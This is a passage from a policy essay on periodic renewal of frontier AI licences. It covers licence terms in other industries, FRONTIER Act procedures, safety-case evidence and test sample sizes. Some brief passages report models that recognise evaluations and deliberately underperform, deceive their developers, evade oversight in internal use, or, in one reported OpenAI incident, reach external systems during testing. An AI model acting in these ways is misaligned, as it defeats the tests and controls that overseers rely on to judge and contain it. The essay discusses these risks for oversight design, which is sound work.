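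An AI licence could work similarly. A company that had filed on time would keep its licence for up to three months after the end date. An official could extend it again only by confirming in writing that there was no sign of a new serious danger. After a second or third extension, the licence would lapse and the authority would have to explain the delay publicly. The company would still bear some risk from slow officials, but it would know about that risk months ahead.

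### How long permissions last in other fields

Most permissions in older industries last much longer than a year.

| Permission | Term | What happens when the term ends |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power reactor | 40 years, then up to 20 years for each renewal | Review centred on ageing equipment |
| French nuclear power reactor | No fixed end date | Full safety review every ten years |
| EU certificate for high-risk AI, product safety laws (Annex I) | Up to 5 years | Extension after reassessment |
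| EU certificate for high-risk AI, listed uses (Annex III) | Up to 4 years | Extension after reassessment |
| EU medicine, current law | 5 years | Usually one renewal, then unlimited |
| EU medicine, new law | Unlimited by default | Renewal only if officials set a five-year limit |

The American and French nuclear reviews differ in scope. The NRC concentrates on whether the operator can manage the ageing of parts such as the reactor vessel. It mostly does not re-examine the plant's original safety basis, because its inspectors enforce that continuously. The French authority also compares the plant with modern standards. In 2021, during the fourth ten-yearly review of the country's oldest operating reactors, it required upgrades to bring them closer to the safety of the newest design.

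The French approach suits AI better. Outsiders discover new ways to get past a model's safeguards, and testers get better at finding dangerous abilities, even though the model's weights do not wear out as a reactor vessel does. A renewal that only checked whether the model still met the standards of its first licence would miss most of what outsiders and testers had learned.

The EU certificates are the only ones in the table for AI, and they cover high-risk uses rather than frontier models in general. The European Commission's *Article 44* sets maximum terms of four and five years, so an assessor can issue a certificate for a shorter period. The provider can ask for an extension, but the assessor has to reassess the system before granting it. The providers of many systems on the Annex III list assess themselves and never need a certificate. The act dates from 2024, so nobody yet knows how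 these renewals will work in practice.

### Why Europe is dropping routine renewals for medicines

European medicines are the most useful comparison, because legislators decided to end most renewals after years of experience with them. Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, which describes the European Parliament's negotiating position, contrasts the current five-year term with unlimited validity. The Parliament wanted the European Commission to keep the option of a five-year limit where there were safety concerns.

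The final agreement went the same way. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) says that under the reform, an authorisation will be valid indefinitely by default, unless its scientific committees require a renewal on safety grounds. It says this avoids the "unnecessary administrative burden" of renewals. According to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, the Parliament approved the reform on 25 November 2026, and the EU published it on 3 December. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will apply only from December 2028. EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes the two years in between as a transition, in which member states have to update their national laws.

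Medicine authorisations with a time limit still go through renewal. The authority weighs the medicine's benefits against its risks again, and if it renews the authorisation, the time limit is normally removed. According to Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, the authorisation stays valid if the authority has not decided by the end date.

Drug companies have asked for simpler renewals in other countries too. EFPIA's *Optimizing Marketing Authorization Renewals for Efficiency and Sustainable Access* (2026), a position paper from the European industry's trade association, reports that many authorities still require repeated renewal, usually every five years. Others require it only once, renew automatically, or grant authorisations with no time limit. The paper argues that the complexity of these rules creates duplicate work for companies and regulators. EFPIA's members pay for the applications,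 so they have an interest in this conclusion, but EMA has now said something similar about its own procedure.

Europe's approach to medicines does not show that AI licences should be unlimited too. Europe can drop most renewals because it monitors medicines continuously once they are on sale. Doctors and companies report side effects, and an EMA committee that specialises in such risks can act on them at any time, so a five-yearly renewal mostly covers what officials already know. Monitoring of AI is less developed. The first American duties to report incidents with frontier models are very recent, and a company may not know that somebody has misused its model. A developer can also connect a model to new tools within weeks, whereas a pill stays chemically the same after approval.

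The reform supports varying the licence term according to risk. An AI authority could license a model with a good record and few dangerous abilities for several years, and one whose safeguards are new for a few months. The authority could lengthen these terms as monitoring improved.

### Whether renewals find anything

There is little direct evidence on how often renewals uncover problems that officials did not know about. When EMA announced the reform, it called the burden unnecessary but gave no count of the unsafe medicines that renewals had caught or missed. The French upgrades suggest that thorough reviews can work, but those reviews happen once a decade and involve years of engineering work.

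The American nuclear record is harder to interpret. The NRC has approved nearly every power reactor renewal it has finished reviewing. The reviews might be a formality, or owners might repair their plants before applying or close the ones that would not pass. A 2007 audit by the NRC's inspector general gives some reason to suspect that the reviews are a formality. It found that staff reports on renewals often lacked the detail to show how reviewers had checked the operator's claims.

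Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of whether renewal works. If a developer fixes a weakness in November because it has to file in December, renewal has done some good even if reviewers find nothing. An AI authority could learn more by recording, for each renewal, what the developer changed while preparing its file, what reviewers found, and what they changed as a result. If several years of these records showed almost no changes or findings, the authority would have a good reason to lengthen the licence term.

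### Working out the interval

A simple calculation shows what a shorter term would achieve. Suppose a licensed system starts the year with a valid safety case, the structured argument that it is acceptably safe. Later events can make that argument wrong, for example if somebody publishes a reliable way past the model's safeguards. Assume that such events occur at random, at an average rate of r per year, and that nobody notices until the next renewal, when officials find the problem and the developer corrects it at once.

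The chance that the safety case is still valid t years after a renewal is then e^(−rt). Averaging this over a term of T years gives the share of time with a valid safety case, and the remainder is the share of time with an invalid one:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If r is 0.5, a safety case fails once every two years on average. With a one-year term, the system operates under an invalid safety case about 21% of the time, or roughly 78 days a year. Renewal every six months reduces this to 11.5%, or 42 days a year, and renewal every three months to 6%, or 22 days.

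Nobody has measured r for frontier models. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Assumed failures per year (r) | Renewal every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 21.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 11.5% | 21.3% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 21.3% | 36.8% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 36.8% | 56.8% | 90.0% |

When a failure is unlikely within a single term, the share is close to rT/2. Halving the term roughly halves the time on an invalid safety case but doubles the number of reviews. At r = 0.5, going from one year to six months cuts that time by about 36 days a year and adds one review a year. Going from six months to three cuts it by another 20 days and adds two more reviews. An authority with 20 licensed models would have to do 80 reviews a year on the three-month cycle.

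The age of the evidence matters almost as much as the length of the term. Suppose the authority takes three months to review each file and relies only on what was known on the filing date. Any failure that occurs during the review then goes unnoticed until the next round. At r = 0.5, the share for a one-year term rises from 21% to about 31%. A six-month term with the same delay gives 22%, about the same as a one-year term with no delay. Before doubling the number of renewals, an authority should see whether it can speed up its reviews or require developers to update their files.

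The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers catch every failure. A review that misses half of them would leave some in place for another full term. The calculation also treats failures as independent, although one new attack method could defeat the safeguards of many models on the same day. Finally, it gives every day of failure equal weight, although a week with a serious biological flaw in a popular model may matter more than a year with a small error in an obscure one.

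### How much AI changes in a year

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, tracks the length of the longest tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI models can complete half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80% of the time.

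If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every seven months, they can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long after a year. If it doubles every four months, the tasks are eight times as long after a year, 2.8 times after six months and 1.7 times after three. A five-year term, the maximum for some EU certificates, would cover 15 doublings at the faster rate, if the trend lasted that long.

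These figures concern the best models available. A licensed model that stays the same does not improve with them, but attackers can use newer models to look for weaknesses in it, and customers can connect it to more capable tools. The developer may also retrain it. The measure is a rough guide to danger, since it mostly covers software work, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure the newest models. Still, these numbers make it hard to defend a term of several years for a frontier model. A year is probably the longest sensible starting point, with shorter terms for systems whose safeguards are untested.

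### Reviews that an event sets off

Shortening licence terms is an inefficient way to catch a problem that somebody already knows about. The law can instead require a review after certain events, such as a serious incident, a new dangerous ability, or a new method of attack that works on the model. If a company discovers in April that an intruder has copied its model's weights, it makes no sense for the authority to wait until the following March to review the licence.

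In the simple model, suppose that half of all failures come to light immediately in this way and the developer corrects them at once. The other half go unnoticed until renewal, so the rate of unnoticed failures falls from 0.5 to 0.25 a year. With a one-year term, the system then operates on an invalid safety case for 11.5% of the time. Renewing every six months without this reporting would give the same figure but require more reviews. The result depends on fast reporting and repair, neither of which is certain.

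The FRONTIER Act has two procedures of this kind, although neither leads to a decision on a licence. They would apply to very large developers, which would also have to be assessed at least every six months by a licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the first procedure, the Under Secretary of Commerce could demand an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or to respond to a significant change in risk. The bill's examples of such a change are a critical safety incident and a substantial modification.

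The IVO starts the second procedure. If new information, an unexpected ability or a change to the model convinces it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it would have to report this to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. The same duty applies if its earlier recommendations are no longer enough, or if something the developer told officials after the last assessment is no longer accurate. The developer would have seven days to describe its response to the IVO, which would then have seven days to give an opinion on it. The response and the opinion would have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. The exchange could therefore take four weeks from the IVO's conclusion, and the model could stay in use throughout unless the government issued an emergency order.

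The House of Representatives text defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. If academics published a new way past a model's safeguards, that would not count as an incident until one of these events occurred. It could still be "new information" that the IVO must report, but only if the IVO concluded that it undermined an earlier finding. A licensing law could avoid relying on the IVO's judgement by listing a successful new attack as a trigger.

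Reviews triggered by events cannot replace renewal entirely, because somebody has to notice the event and report it. A developer has an incentive to decide that a worrying test result falls just below the threshold. Some risks also build up without any event, for example when a company makes fifty small updates or gradually moves its safety staff to other work. With a fixed renewal date, officials examine the system even if nobody has reported anything.

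### The FRONTIER Act's yearly disclosure statement

The FRONTIER Act includes a requirement that resembles an annual licence. Under section 4(k), a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. It would have to renew the statement every year and pay a fee that covers the cost of the system. It would have to renew sooner if it transferred ownership of a model or if the information in the statement changed materially. The duty would begin one year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever came later.

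The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people whom officials can contact, but it contains no safety evidence. The owners include anyone with a stake of 5% or more in a privately held company, now or in the past five years, while the threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed.

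Section 4(k) also gives officials no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer meets the section's requirements by filing truthful information and paying the fee, so this is registration rather than licensing, even though operating without a statement would be unlawful. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year, which is small for any company that spends enough on AI to count as a large developer. The maximum penalty for breaching the bill's transparency and reporting rules more generally is $1 million a day.

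Under the bill, a large developer would have to review its safety framework at least once a year, and an outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. The developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. None of these duties affects the disclosure statement, so a company whose auditor had found serious failures in January could renew its statement in February by confirming its address and owners and paying the fee.

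Congress could turn the statement into a real renewal by building on what the bill already has: a yearly date, a fee and a ban on operating without a current filing. It would have to require the safety evidence in the filing, give the Under Secretary the power to refuse a filing, and set a deadline for the decision. The last two changes would be harder to pass, because they would give the government a veto over models, a power the bill's sponsors left out.

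## The safety evidence to be shown again at renewal

Officials need safety evidence to decide whether a model may stay on the market, and developers would probably present it as a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and health care have since adopted them too.

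*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The company whose licence runs out on 1 March might claim that its chatbot gives novices no serious help with making a pathogen. Its evidence might be a trial in which novices with the chatbot planned laboratory work no better than novices with a search engine. The argument then has to explain why a test of planning on paper is a fair substitute for a test of the laboratory work itself. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for omitting the argument and supporting a claim about cyberattacks directly with evidence.

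*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". New tools or new kinds of customer can therefore take the system outside the context its safety case covers.

### Why a safety case goes out of date

Suppose the company wrote its first safety case before the release on 1 March. By December it has trained the model further to improve its coding, which casts doubt on the old test results. Hospitals, which the company had not expected as customers, have started to use the model, and they fall outside the old scope. Hobbyists have published software that lets the model work through long projects alone, and a university has published a harder biology test on which older models do surprisingly well. These last two developments would undermine the safety case even if the company had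 changed nothing.

Older industries rarely face all of this at once. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes three traditional assumptions: the system stays fairly stable, the evidence does too, and people manage any changes. It finds that AI agents challenge all three, because their prompts and tools change and AI tools may now select, summarise or even produce the evidence. A renewal file should therefore state which parts of the evidence came from an AI system and who checked them.

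The licence holder may not control changes to the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. A hospital supplier that relies on such a model would have to get its provider to keep the old version available, or at least to announce updates early enough for new tests.

Officials should expect some renewal files to contain a new safety argument as well as new test results. When the UK AI Security Institute set out its plans for research on safety cases, it wrote that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. Capability tests were therefore enough to support a safety case for those risks. Once tests show that a model has those abilities, the developer needs a different argument, for example that its safeguards will stop anyone from using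 them.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can use voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, offers a practical way to find out when a safety argument has failed. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code requires developers who follow it to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Developers must update it if one of those conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially, or if there is a serious incident or near miss. New research can also trigger an update, for example by showing that an old test was misleading.

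An American renewal could start from a similar list. The company might have written that its biology argument would fail if the model passed a certain test or if customers could fine-tune it. In December, officials would check each condition. Because the company writes the list, it has a reason to make the conditions narrow. Officials would do well to examine them closely when first licensing the model, before the company knows which ones will matter.

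### What the developer can carry over

A developer should not have to repeat every assessment each year, and the Code does not require developers to duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which is about machines such as robots and cars, recommends linking each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind it, so that developers can tell which assessments still apply. Some updates require new checks on only one component, while others invalidate several claims at once. A company that replaces its spam filter can probably keep its biology results, but retraining the model puts most of the results on the model's behaviour in doubt.

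Developers will also want to know which evidence to replace first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) ranks doubtful claims by how much they matter for safety and how much new evidence would cost, and reserves manual work for the high-stakes ones. Cost should count for less in a licensing system, because the developer saves the money while the public bears the risk.

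Evidence can also carry over from one model to another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra work to do for them. This assumes that the smaller models are no more dangerous than Opus, which their size does not guarantee, as o1-mini showed. The developer should therefore test them at least briefly.

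Lee and colleagues offer a template for a model that has changed, whose main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal procedure for the change, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that its live measurements have stayed within limits the developer set beforehand. The developer also includes a record of who approved the update.

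If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, five acceptable updates can together make the system unacceptable. The company should therefore compare the December version with the version that officials first licensed, as well as with the November version.

Lee and colleagues also build on an earlier idea, the Dynamic Safety-Case Management System, which links safety claims to live measurements. If the share of blocked attacks fell below a set level, for example, software could flag the claim that depended on it. The yearly file would then be a copy of a document the developer already kept up to date. Lee and colleagues concede that nobody has the tools to do this at the scale of frontier AI. The flow of data could overwhelm reviewers, and software is still poor at revising an argument when a model's behaviour changes.

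A safety case that is easy to update can become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. By the same reasoning, a renewal file should explain the developer's decisions during the year, such as which training data it removed and which features it held back.

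### Dangerous capabilities and behaviour

Dangerous capability tests measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, for example in biology or hacking. The developer can carry over last year's results if the weights, tools and computing time per answer are the same and nobody has found a better way to test. If the developer trains the model further, it has to run the tests again. It should also repeat the hardest tests every year, even if the model hasn't changed, because testers get better at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities.

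A higher score counts as a failure only if it passes a limit that the safety case relied on and the developer has not put the safeguards for the higher level in place. To let officials judge the scores, the Code requires developers to describe how they ran each relevant test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to check whether a test makes sense, but far too few to estimate how often the model fails.

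Behaviour and alignment tests measure what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm. Testers might give it a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, then see whether it breaks the rule and hides this from its operator. Very little of this evidence carries over to renewal, because behaviour can change with the prompt, the tools and any further training. The developer should run the tests again on the exact version that customers use.

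Models used inside the company matter too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, out of concern that these might get around oversight. A deployment licence does not cover internal use, so the law would have to extend the file of safety evidence to include it.

A sensible standard for failure is serious misbehaviour that the developer can neither explain nor prevent. Refusing renewal over every odd result would be unreasonable, because a large model will do something strange in a long enough test. Lee and colleagues describe how engineers propose several causes for a fault, test each one and then apply a fix, but warn that this process invites confirmation bias. The developer should therefore test the fix on scenarios that its engineers did not use while designing it.

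### Safeguards and the security of the weights

Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filters that block dangerous answers, and checks on who may use a feature. The company can reuse its description of a safeguard that has not changed, but last year's test results are weak evidence that it still works, because attackers have had a year to look for ways around it. The company should repeat the old attacks to make sure they still fail, then pay skilled people to try new ones. The safeguards fail if these testers get prohibited help more often, or with less effort, than the safety case allowed.

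The Code asks developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from a fully elicited model. This comparison is especially useful at renewal. If the model has become much more capable over the year while the risk with safeguards has stayed the same, the safety case depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and officials should spend more time on them.

Evidence about the security of the weights resembles evidence from other high-security industries. The company can carry over findings about buildings and hardware it has not altered. It should update the list of people and programs with access to the weights, and hire an outside team to try to steal them. The Code's glossary describes one kind of attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months, with a budget of up to €1 million and no access at the start. If the hired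 team reaches the weights with fewer resources than that, the company has failed.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI licensing modelled on aviation, argues that more capable models attract more attempts at theft, so security controls that were adequate one year may be too weak the next. It would tie the required security to the model's expected abilities. Officials have good reason to be strict about security, since a company cannot recall stolen weights.

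### Monitoring results and the year's incidents

Monitoring results have to be new because they describe the past year. The company should report how many conversations the system handled, what share it checked, how many it flagged and how many turned out to be serious. Without the first two numbers, officials cannot tell a safe model from one that nobody monitored. The company fails if a measurement went outside its agreed limit and nobody acted, or if the company has too little data to tell whether the limits were met.

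Medicine and transport already have some experience with collecting safety evidence after deployment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors deployed medical imaging AI across multiple health facilities. The review also describes a wider pattern of "continuous recertification", in which the safety argument changes along with the system. For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats data from the road as the main source for improving a safety argument, and new laws and standards as further reasons to revise it. Misuse of a chatbot is harder to observe than a car crash, so AI monitoring will probably give weaker evidence for some time.

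The file should list all serious incidents and near misses, with the cause of each and what the company did about it. An incident should not automatically lead to refusal, because that would give companies a strong reason not to look for incidents. A company should fail renewal if it hid an incident, or if a cause it claimed to have fixed led to another one.

An incident at one company can also make another company's safety case out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems), network access and permissions. Any developer that had relied on similar isolation should explain in its next file why the same thing would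 not happen to it. Under the Code, incidents involving a similar model can be grounds for an update.

### Pairing each requirement with an experiment

So far the developer chooses what to argue and how to support it. In aviation the regulator has more control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer work from a certification basis, a list of requirements that a new aircraft has to meet. For example, Salvador notes that a two-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet on take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and that its emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing.

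Under Salvador's plan, a new Federal AI Administration would write a certification basis for each model while the developer was training it. The developer would write a plan with an experiment for every requirement, then run the experiments after training. The agency would check the results and, if the model met every requirement, approve it for deployment under stated conditions.

Salvador wants the requirements to be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive. A requirement is demonstrable if a test can reliably distinguish a model that meets it from one that does not. "The model must be fair" would be hard to test, while a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named bias benchmark is specific enough. Together, the requirements should cover enough to give high confidence that the model is ready for deployment. Salvador acknowledges that these aims conflict, because a list of very precise requirements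 can leave gaps while giving an illusion of safety.

The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador gives the example of an AI model that can browse the internet by itself, which might have to obey the files websites use to set where automated visitors may go. If the company in our example added browsing in July, this condition would become part of its basis in time for the December file.

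A certification basis would make renewal easier to organise, because officials could mark each of its requirements as still met, due for a new test or out of date. They would also have to look for missing requirements, since a model could meet every requirement written in 2026 and still have a danger that researchers discovered in 2027.

A longer list of requirements also makes a compliant model more likely to fail a test by chance. Suppose a basis has 50 requirements, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a compliant model. If the errors are independent, a fully compliant model passes all 50 tests only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). The law should therefore allow a second test after a single failure, but with a larger sample that the developer and officials agree on in advance, so that the developer cannot repeat a test until the model passes.

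### Broad principles or detailed rules

Salvador's climb gradient is a detailed rule. A law could instead state a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, and let developers work out how to comply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Rules are more predictable and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet their wording rather than their purpose. Principles adapt better, but they leave developers less certain how to comply and cost more to enforce.

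They recommend starting mostly with principles, watching closely how developers comply, and building up the regulator's expertise quickly. Rules should take over as knowledge improves. This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might want more rules from the start. Close oversight matters most, because a principle that nobody enforces leaves the company to decide what is safe.

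A renewal cycle could help officials move from principles to rules. After three rounds, they would have files showing how different developers tested for the same danger. If one method had clearly worked best, they could require it from the next round. This would also reduce the unpredictability that thezvi objected to, since developers would have months to prepare for a new rule.

Feakins and colleagues would resist part of this, since they object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards. Safety cases, they argue, are meant to stay flexible and fit the particular system. But their objection applies more to the argument than to how a developer reports its tests. The authority could set a minimum number of runs, require developers to disclose failed ones, and keep some tests identical from year to year, while leaving each developer free to make its own argument. Without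 some fixed tests, officials could not tell whether a model had become more dangerous or the developer had changed its method.

### How many test runs are enough

Suppose testers try to get the chatbot to give dangerous instructions, and it refuses every time in n independent attempts. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

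(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 475 runs to show a rate below 1%.

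A failure rate below 1% may not be good enough. If a safeguard fails in exactly 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass a 300-run test with no failures about 74% of the time.

Renewal also requires a comparison between years, which usually takes more runs. Officials might want an 80% chance of noticing a real increase in the failure rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed depends on how common failures are and how much the rate has changed.

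| Failure rate last year | Failure rate this year | Runs needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

With only 300 runs a year, officials would notice a doubling from 1% to 2% about one time in six. Under the template from Lee and colleagues, a developer shows "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version, so it could pass by running a small test that would miss almost any change. Elsewhere they describe a better approach, non-inferiority testing, in which the developer has to show with stated confidence that the new version is worse by no more than an agreed margin, which is harder to do with a small test.

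Their own case study shows how easily small samples mislead. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for contracts. Over 200 synthetic cases, 2.8% of reviews were inconsistent with the AI model and 3.0% with two humans. The authors conclude that the AI-based process "can be safely adopted" and report 95% confidence that the AI rate is below their 5% limit. If these rates are shares of the 200 cases, the difference between them is less than one case, and a standard calculation puts the upper bound for the AI rate slightly above 5%. The pilot gives no sign that the AI model made reviews less consistent, but it would take many more cases to rule that out.

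All these calculations assume independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 prompts used ten times each, and the model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. The company then has only 30 independent results, and its upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Testers should therefore write many different prompts, and the file should include both the number of prompts and the number of runs.

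Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Before testing, the company and officials should agree on which comparisons will decide the renewal. A worrying result on any of the others should be treated as a reason to look more closely.

It may be practical to run 30,000 short conversations, but not 30,000 tasks that each take an AI agent several hours. For rare failures in long tasks, the company may have to combine safeguards. Two independent barriers that each fail 1% of the time would fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, and a few hundred runs could test each barrier. But a single attack might defeat both, so the company should also test the second barrier with the attacks that got past the first.

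### What the tests can miss

Benchmarks become saturated, which means most new models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. This can happen quickly. Salvador reports that on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, a model from before 2020 scored 32.4%, when random guessing would give 25%. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as human experts. A biology test with the same history could not show whether this year's model was more dangerous than last year's.

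Harder tests can replace a saturated one, but developers and officials need to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one year, or they will not be able to compare results between years. A saturated test still shows that the model has the ability it measures. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, because it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

Tests may also differ from real use. A model might refuse a blunt request from a tester but answer the same question when a user spreads it over several days and mixes it with legitimate work. The Code suggests that developers document how the test setting differs from the real world and use varied settings. Monitoring provides a further check, but only for failures it can detect. If tests predict one failure in 10,000 conversations and monitoring finds one in 500, the tests are missing something, and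 the company should redesign them before renewal. Testing at several points also helps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' policies typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Developers have published examples of models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A model that recognises tests could look weaker or better behaved in December than it was when customers used it during the year. More runs do not help, because 30,000 runs in a setting that the model recognises only measure precisely how it behaves during tests.

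Testers can partly guard against a model behaving differently when it is tested. They can build scenarios from real conversations, so that the tests are harder to tell apart from ordinary use, and compare the results with monitoring data. They can train the model briefly on the test tasks to see whether it was holding back. They can also read its written reasoning for signs that it noticed the test, although the Code warns that this reasoning may become harder for humans to read. If these checks leave serious doubt, the developer should not base its safety case on the model's good behaviour. It could instead ask for a narrower licence, such as one that denies the model network access and requires a person to approve every action that would be hard to reverse.

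## Who checks the evidence

The company with the December file ran most of the tests itself, chose which results to emphasize and wrote the argument that connects them. Somebody else has to check that work before officials rely on it. Officials could test the model themselves, the company could hire an auditor, or the authority could license private verifiers and require the company to use one.

American states are only starting to require an outside check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluators. CSIS reports that legislators removed similar requirements from California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they became law.

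### Three possible checkers

Government testers can run the same tests on every developer and draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't depend on developers for business. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models on a voluntary basis. CSIS lists the center's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. But the government has to compete for staff with the companies it tests, and political appointees could put pressure on the testers.

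When a company hires its own auditor, the government pays almost nothing, but the company can choose a lenient one. Licensing auditors limits this, because an auditor that is too lenient can lose the right to work for any client.

What the outsider has to judge also matters. Suppose the company's safety framework promises a biology test that has since become too easy, and the company runs it as promised. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would find nothing wrong, but a verifier who checks whether the framework is adequate should object to the test. The FRONTIER Act uses both checks. Every large developer has a yearly compliance audit, and an IVO also assesses the adequacy of the very large developers' frameworks.

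### An assessment under the FRONTIER Act

Under section 5 of the House of Representatives text, an IVO could demand unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential information. If a restriction materially limited the work, the IVO would have to describe it in its report. The assessment would include models that the developer uses only internally.

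The IVO would decide how often to report, subject to a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back while it prepared an answer. If the report arrived on 1 June, the deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 June | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections |
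| 22 June | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough |
| 1 July | The developer sends the Under Secretary a further report that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

The IVO's seven-day reports on outdated findings, and any assessments the Under Secretary ordered, would be in addition to this cycle. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

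The procedure is weakest when the opinion of 22 June is negative. Section 5 sets fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to retain an IVO, blocks the IVO's access, misses a report or misleads officials in a report, but it sets no fine for a developer that responds on time with an inadequate plan. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this gap, because they would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". However, that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may refer only to their failings. In a licensing system, a negative opinion would become evidence in the renewal decision, and the developer would have to answer it to keep its licence.

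IVOs would also have to make a judgement that goes beyond engineering, because the bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO can measure how often a filter fails, but no test can show whether faster drug research is worth a small added chance of a mass-casualty attack. The Under Secretary would approve each IVO's methods, so officials could settle some of these trade-offs in advance. If they don't, two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

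### How a verifier would lose its licence

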